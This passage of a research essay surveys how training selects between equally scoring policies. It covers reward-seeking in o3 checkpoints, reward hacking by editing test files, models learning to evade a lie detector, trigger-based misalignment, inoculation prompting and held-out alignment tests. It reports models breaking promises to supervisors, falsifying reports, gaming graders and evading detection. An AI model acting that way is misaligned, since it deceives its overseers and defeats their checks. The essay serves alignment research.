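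*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses the first model to distinguish *reward-seeking* (reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it) from *reward-hacking* (earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend). Both models write the same program and get the same score, but the first is a reward-seeker and not a reward-hacker, while the second is neither.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to tell such models apart. Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behavior changed too.

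The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that described the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so a model could not just copy the behavior. Stating the preferences in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model may doubt the claim or suspect a test.

A first version of the method failed because a change in behavior didn't reveal whom the model was trying to please. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents saying that European law favored a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must favor that style too, and adopted it.

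The final version puts two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants feature f, such as single quotation marks in code, while the other party wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

where R is how often the model's output has feature f. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, one that sides with the grader has a positive gap, and one that sides with the other party has a negative gap.

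The researchers first tried this on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it pointed slightly more to graders than to users for the version trained to please users, perhaps because that training had a weaker effect.

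They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

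| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to regulators, and in three neutral features of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, while gaps between other parties changed little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks but small or uncertain on others.

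Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might recall the documents more often because they absorb them better or reason longer. They found that neither these explanations nor the others they considered accounted for the results. But the results come from one training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure.

Højmark and colleagues also don't show that the two policies tied in o3's training. A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend tie only when the grader rewards the intended behavior every time. Wherever the grader made predictable mistakes, the reward-seeker would have scored higher. The experiment therefore shows which kind of policy became more common, but not whether the scores favored it.

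Two other models in the same study show a case in which they did. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained them on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. For one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

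In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the o3 result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have made it a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behavior. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either.

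### Steady test scores can hide a difference in reward

Two policies can score the same on the measure that developers watch and still earn different rewards in training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes four training environments built with loopholes. In one, a model could earn reward by appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. In the others, it could do so by copying text to raise an automatic metric, overwriting an exposed field that held its score, or overstating its confidence that its answers were right.

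Models often found these loopholes without anyone telling them to. In some cases their ordinary task scores stayed the same or rose as they used the loopholes more, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no problem.

This was a tie only in the task score. The shortcuts earned more reward, so training directly favored them, and the study provides little evidence about how training resolves a true tie. The study also found that shortcuts transferred to other settings in limited ways, and that student models picked them up when trained on a cheating model's outputs. In several cases, shortcuts learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned by imitation.

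### Does varied training favor reward-seeking?

Højmark and colleagues argue that a wider range of training tasks is not enough to remove a reward-seeker, because it adapts to each new task by working out what its grader rewards. More varied training does work against a policy with a fixed bad habit, because new inputs can break a coverage tie, and the policy will sooner or later face a task where the habit lowers its score.

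Variety could even make reward-seeking more likely. The behavioral selection model, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's account of training, gives one reason. It treats a network as a collection of computational patterns that gain influence when the actions they lead to earn reward. The earlier example of three coding agents with different aims and the same top score is based on this model.

One of those agents was a patchwork of narrow habits. It ties with a reward-seeker on tasks where it already has the right habits. On an unfamiliar training task, however, the reward-seeker may be able to work out a high-scoring answer while the patchwork has no suitable habit. The reward-seeker then scores higher until the patchwork learns one, and by then the reward-seeker may have become dominant. Score differences during training can therefore affect which policy training produces, even though the two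 finished policies tie.

The same account allows the opposite outcome. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one habit for each may be enough. Narrow habits can also be faster, because the model doesn't have to reason about the grader.

*Physics of RL* turns the argument into a toy mathematical model. It simulates equations and trains no language model. In each attempt at a task, the imaginary learner either reasons about reward or doesn't. Each approach has its own skill, which improves with use, and both skills can eventually reach the same maximum score. In simplified form, the share p of attempts that involve reasoning about reward changes at a rate proportional to

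p(1 − p) · (R − L)

where R is the current average score with such reasoning and L is the average score without it. Once both approaches reach the maximum, R equals L and the share stops changing. Training then keeps whatever mixture it had reached when the scores became equal.

Task variety can affect which policy training produces because lessons transfer between tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lesson about reasoning from the grader's point of view carries over to every other task at one-tenth strength, while a lesson about a narrow habit carries over at one-hundredth. With a single task, the model learns both approaches equally fast. With 101 tasks, each task also benefits from lessons on the other 100, so the model learns the first approach 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as fast as with one task, and the second only 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 times as fast.

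In the simulations, reward-seeking came to dominate when there were enough kinds of task, even if it started out rare. The rarer it was at first, the more kinds of task were needed, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average from the start and that it transfers at least as well as narrower skills. The equations also treat the two approaches as separate, so getting better at programming without thinking about reward does not improve the learner's programming when it does think about reward. One commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for the extra reasoning. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

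Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It also reports tests on real models and training pipelines. Such measurements could test the mostly qualitative arguments about which traits spread.

Like a reward-seeking model, a model that tries to do what its developers intend has a single aim that applies to every task. If the evaluators reward the intended behavior, training on varied tasks may favor both of these models over one with a collection of narrow habits, without favoring either over the other. The toy model compares reward-seeking only with narrow habits, so it can't show whether training favors reward-seeking over doing what developers intend.

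### How close do these experiments come to the vault?

A direct test of the vault case would need a model that has learned some fact, and an evaluator who is right about every training question but would be wrong about that fact. The researchers would need to know the truth themselves. They could train the model to match the evaluator's answers, then ask it about the fact and check whether its answer is true or matches the evaluator's mistake.

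None of the experiments above does all of this. The sentence and maze experiments have close or exact ties, but their rules don't involve predicting what anyone believes. A network that relies on shape rather than color might learn more easily either to translate its own knowledge or to model a person. In the experiments on persuasive wrong answers and weak supervisors, the training supervision contained mistakes, so a model that copied them could score higher than an honest one.

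The broken-promises experiment comes closer to the vault case, because the late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. But the promise was about the model's own tool use, which a supervisor with a record of its actions could check. The implanted beliefs were also about what the grader rewarded, not what the grader judged to be true. The human-pleasing reporter in the vault only has to predict what a person would believe, and it can do that without considering reward.

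Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other tendencies, and one could adapt it to this case. Suppose two copies of a model read documents saying that a date calculation fails in leap years. One copy also reads that engineers know about the flaw, and the other reads that engineers consider the calculation correct. Researchers ask each copy whether a program that uses the calculation is correct. An honest reporter would say no in both cases, while a human-pleasing reporter would say yes in the second. Both sets of documents would have to describe the flaw clearly, or the second copy might trust the engineers and sincerely believe that the program is correct.

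## What can developers change so that training picks the honest policy?

Developers can change the learning algorithm by penalizing complexity or computation time, but Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each penalty they examined. Developers can also change what the evaluator sees, which inputs they train on, what the model has learned before scoring begins, and how they choose among finished models.

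### Showing the evaluator more

When policies tie because the evaluator lacks information, developers can break the tie by supplying it, for example by showing the evaluator the listing of the backup disk. Often the information exists, but the rater can't find or understand it in the time available. An AI assistant can help by looking up facts or pointing out possible errors. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the rater decides which is right, in the hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones. Developers can also have the evaluator score each step of a solution, so that a guess followed by sloppy, invented steps scores lower than a sound calculation.

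In the studies by Jain and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues, combining people with an AI judge or giving them simple aids brought little or no overall gain.

Better evidence usually shrinks the set of policies that tie with the honest one, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an assistant exposes half of the false answers that a rater used to accept. A policy that gives all of those answers now scores lower, but one that gives only the unexposed half still ties with the honest policy. Scoring steps has a similar limit, because a model can reach an answer by a shortcut and then write out flawless working. In a debate about the vault, the system arguing that the diamond is gone has no evidence to show the rater if the theft left no trace that a person could check.

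### Training with a lie detector

When developers run out of outside evidence, they could look for signs of lying in the model's activations. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when such a lie detector influences the scores.

Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to minors, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive reply says no. They trained a simple classifier to recognize such lies from a language model's activations, using correct labels for 5 percent of the examples.

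Simulated raters then compared the remaining replies with the detector's help. They liked lies unless the detector flagged them, so an undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a lie picked at random is worth on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

At t = 0.7 this is −0.1, well below the 1 point for the truth. A policy that lies indiscriminately would therefore score lower than an honest one. Lying scores higher only if the policy learns which lies the detector misses.

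Whether the model learned to evade the detector depended on the detector and the learning algorithm. GRPO scores replies that the model writes during training, so the model can discover lies that the detector misses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on a fixed set of compared replies, so it can't try new ones. The table gives results for three trained models.

| Learning algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Lies among the trained model's replies |
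|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the share of lies jumped to more than 85 percent once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of them. Under DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

A KL penalty helped too, because the reference model was fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but under a weak one about 90 percent of replies were undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, every reply followed one template that opened with a cautious phrase about initial reports.

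The undetected lies in this experiment scored higher than the truth. If the raters had been unable to tell lies from the truth, the two would have tied. Adding the detector would then have narrowed the tied class to honest policies and policies whose lies all escape detection. Any signal that developers use for scoring becomes part of the evaluator and has its own blind spots.

The detector's scores show how little the policy had to change. Most of the lies from the GRPO model in the table's second row scored below the threshold for a flag, but many still scored far higher than truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. The detector treated all replies below the threshold the same, so it created no training pressure to lower their scores further.

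Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, algorithms that limit experimentation, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training. They doubt that the penalty will remain practical, since developers of reasoning models now use much weaker ones. A more accurate reward model generally led to more lying, which suggests that more capable systems may find the detector's gaps more easily. Every lie in the experiment contradicted facts in the prompt, so the researchers always had correct labels for training the detector, but they would have none for facts hidden from them.

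### How far can developers read a model's internals?

A detector trained on human labels is itself a small reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense, so the same tie arises. Even if people label every training example correctly, the detector could learn to track either what the model represents as true or what the model predicts people will believe.

Some newer tools don't need such labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where Opus believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

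This reward can't rule out a misleading description that works as a code, and neither can the prize entrants' proposals to reward a reporter for helping a second AI. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, but they found that the explanations became more informative during training anyway. They also checked their audit findings with independent methods.

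Other tools are designed to detect a particular kind of misbehavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it in real time.

As of December 2026, developers use such tools but can't rely on them alone. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

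Developers increasingly need these tools because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. An evaluator who reads only the written reasoning will therefore miss more of the differences between policies.

### Adding questions with known answers

Developers can also break a tie by training on inputs where the policies give different answers, as long as they know which answer is right. They could stage thefts in the vault and fake the camera footage. Raters who watched the footage would say the diamond was safe, but the developers would score the reporter against their own records of the thefts. The honest reporter would then outscore the human-pleasing one on each staged theft.

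Training on staged thefts rules out a reporter that predicts what ordinary raters would believe, but not one that predicts what the developers would believe, because the developers know about every theft they staged. That reporter gets the same training score as the honest one, yet gives the wrong answer about a theft that neither the raters nor the developers could discover. A reporter could also learn to recognize staged thefts by some detail that real ones lack.

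Adding a question helps only if someone can score the answer correctly. If a fact is hidden from everyone who supplies labels, their labels record only what they believe, which is the answer the human-pleasing reporter gives. Waiting can help with facts that eventually come to light, such as whether a forecast comes true, but some facts never do.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed checking the reason behind a model's prediction, a method meant to work without such labels. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that a model normally predicts coherent camera footage because the camera records a coherent world, but after tampering it predicts coherent footage because someone designed the fake to look coherent.

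Even when the right answers are known, adding good examples may fix a model's behavior only on inputs like those examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. When the researchers asked the model general questions, it never gave a misaligned answer. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

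Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced larger effects. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. When a prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 percent. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behavior. Some models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code.

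The harmless examples had ruled out a policy of misbehaving everywhere. But the recipe data contained no general questions about fishing, so a policy of misbehaving whenever the sea comes up still scored the same as a policy of poisoning only fish recipes. To break that tie, developers would have to guess which cue the model had picked up and add good examples containing it.

### Giving a reason for the behavior

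When two policies get the same score, developers can try to influence which one the model tends to follow in the first place. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this is especially promising for a model's motives, since many motives can produce the same high-scoring actions. Training puts little pressure on a model to undo this influence, because a model with a better motive can earn the same reward.

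Developers can change the training prompts, and one way to do so is *inoculation prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to math questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

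Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the model gives the training example a low probability p, because the loss is −ln p. If the instruction raises the probability of answering in Spanish from 0.01 to 0.90, the loss from that choice falls from about 4.6 to 0.1. Making the model more inclined to speak Spanish in general can then reduce the loss only slightly further.

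When every training input includes an instruction to answer in Spanish, a policy of always speaking Spanish fits the examples no better than one of speaking Spanish on request. The starting model already follows the second policy, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Without the instruction, the examples would teach the model to answer ordinary questions in Spanish, and a policy that answers them in English would fit badly.

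Tan and colleagues tried the same approach with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and it reduced emergent misalignment in all three of their settings. When a model was learning to write insecure code, an instruction that mentioned errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed. Developers therefore need some idea of what the training might teach by accident.

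Inoculation prompting still leaves a tie between a policy that misbehaves only on request and one that misbehaves whenever a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models misbehaved in response to harmless prompts of a similar form, and even to prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

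*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes an attempted repair in which researchers put the inoculation prompt back and train the model to answer as it does without the prompt. Because this training covers only the prompt they put back, they also have to test the model on paraphrases of it.

A similar instruction might help with the engineer who approves programs that mishandle leap years. During training, developers could tell the model to give the verdict this engineer would give, and after training, they could ask it whether a program is correct. Matching the engineer's mistakes would then be an honest way to follow the instruction. But the scores wouldn't determine how the model answers without the instruction. That would depend on whether the model had started out honest and whether training had changed that.

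### Changing what the model learns beforehand

Developers can also prepare a model by training it on suitable texts before post-training, a stage called midtraining. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token that marks a "quarantine" mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of text describing AI systems that behave badly in this mode but otherwise behave well. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, telling it in the prompt that it was in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt.

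The midtrained model gave misaligned answers 21 percent of the time on new questions of the same kind, compared with 49 percent for a model with the same prompt but no midtraining. On a broader set of tests, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. The midtrained models still picked up harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. Midtraining on texts about other kinds of bad behavior also reduced risky advice, so the model had learned more than a rule about one subject.

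However, ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well and needed no midtraining. The results didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to the fine-tuning prompts also brought back some misbehavior without the special token, much as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

OpenAI has tried to strengthen good behavior in general instead of confining bad behavior to a special context. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote scenarios meant to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. Each scenario had its own scoring criteria. In one, a user can't find a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. A good answer withdraws the claim without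 inventing another source.

These scenarios replaced 5 percent of a standard reinforcement learning mixture. A comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computation. The model trained with the scenarios beat it on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

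The gains extended to subjects that the added training didn't cover. When the extra 5 percent contained only health conversations, the model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including ones for deception and cheating on code tasks. When the extra data excluded health and science, the model still improved on health evaluations. This suggests that training strengthened some general tendency rather than only teaching correct responses to particular situations.

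Such a tendency might also survive later training. After Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the model with the extra training kept much more of its good behavior outside medicine than the comparison model did. But the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference.

The scoring criteria reward behavior a grader can recognize, such as admitting that a source is missing, so the gains don't show that the model became honest about hidden facts. A model that is honest for its own sake and one that has learned what graders count as honesty would both score well, and both could also improve on other benchmarks whose graders use similar standards. Developers could try to tell them apart with the method of Højmark and colleagues, which changes what a model believes its grader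 wants.

The essay on shaping motives raises the related concern that training might improve only what a model says about itself while something else drives its behavior, much as people find flattering explanations for their own conduct.

### Keeping a test out of training

Developers can leave the training as it is, produce several models, and use one that passes a test kept out of training. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that choosing a model with a test works better than training on the test. In its example, 10 percent of training attempts produce an aligned model, and the test correctly classifies 90 percent of aligned models and 90 percent of misaligned ones. But a small change in weights would turn any misaligned model that fails the test into a misaligned one that passes.

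If developers train on the test, a misaligned model can change just enough to pass and stay misaligned, so the chance of an aligned result probably remains about 10 percent. If they instead discard the models that fail and try again, a passing model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. The essay compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a phrase finds French speakers, but announcing the phrase in advance lets anyone look it up.

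Cundy and Gleave's detector helped produce mostly honest models when it caught enough lies, so the essay goes too far in calling training on a misalignment detector doomed. A reply to the essay, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that almost any training objective already correlates somewhat with alignment, so developers have to decide which measures to train on and which to hold back.

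The benefit of a held-back test depends on how often each kind of model passes. Suppose 20 percent of training runs produce an honest model and 80 percent a human-pleasing one, and the test passes 95 percent of honest models and 30 percent of human-pleasing ones. The chance that a passing model is honest is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 44%

More tests with the same pass rates would raise this figure, provided that their mistakes are independent.

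| Tests the model has passed | Chance that it is honest | Average runs needed to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 |
| 1 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 71% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 89% | 5.2 |

If all three tests pass and fail the same models, passing the second and third leaves the chance at 44 percent. Developers could look for this overlap by training a model against one test and checking whether the others get worse at catching the behavior that remains.

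The runs also have to differ from one another, as the copies of BERT did but most of the larger models in the research on emergent misalignment did not. Changing the data or the starting model between runs would be more useful than changing only the random seed. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a training method always produces honest models and an 80 percent chance that it always produces human-pleasing ones. If the first run passes the test, the chance that the model is honest rises to 44 percent. But developers who keep retraining until a model passes will eventually get one with either kind of method. If they ignore the failures along the way, the pass is no evidence of honesty, and the chance is back at 20 percent.

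The test also becomes less reliable when developers use its results to decide what to try next, because each round selects for models that pass, including those that pass for the wrong reasons. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training on the test directly, but it grows with the number of rounds.

Developers also need to know how often the test catches faults, which a model's score doesn't show. *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97 percent pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60 percent of faults than if it catches 99 percent. It suggests training models to have known faults and counting how many the test finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, as they were for the reward models in *RewardBench 2*, so the count could overstate how many faults the test catches.

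Developers can test for honest reporting with facts that the raters in training didn't know, such as thefts that the developers staged and never used for scoring. An honest reporter would describe those thefts correctly, while one that predicts what ordinary raters believe would miss them. A reporter that predicts the developers' own beliefs would pass as often as the honest one, so the test couldn't distinguish those two.
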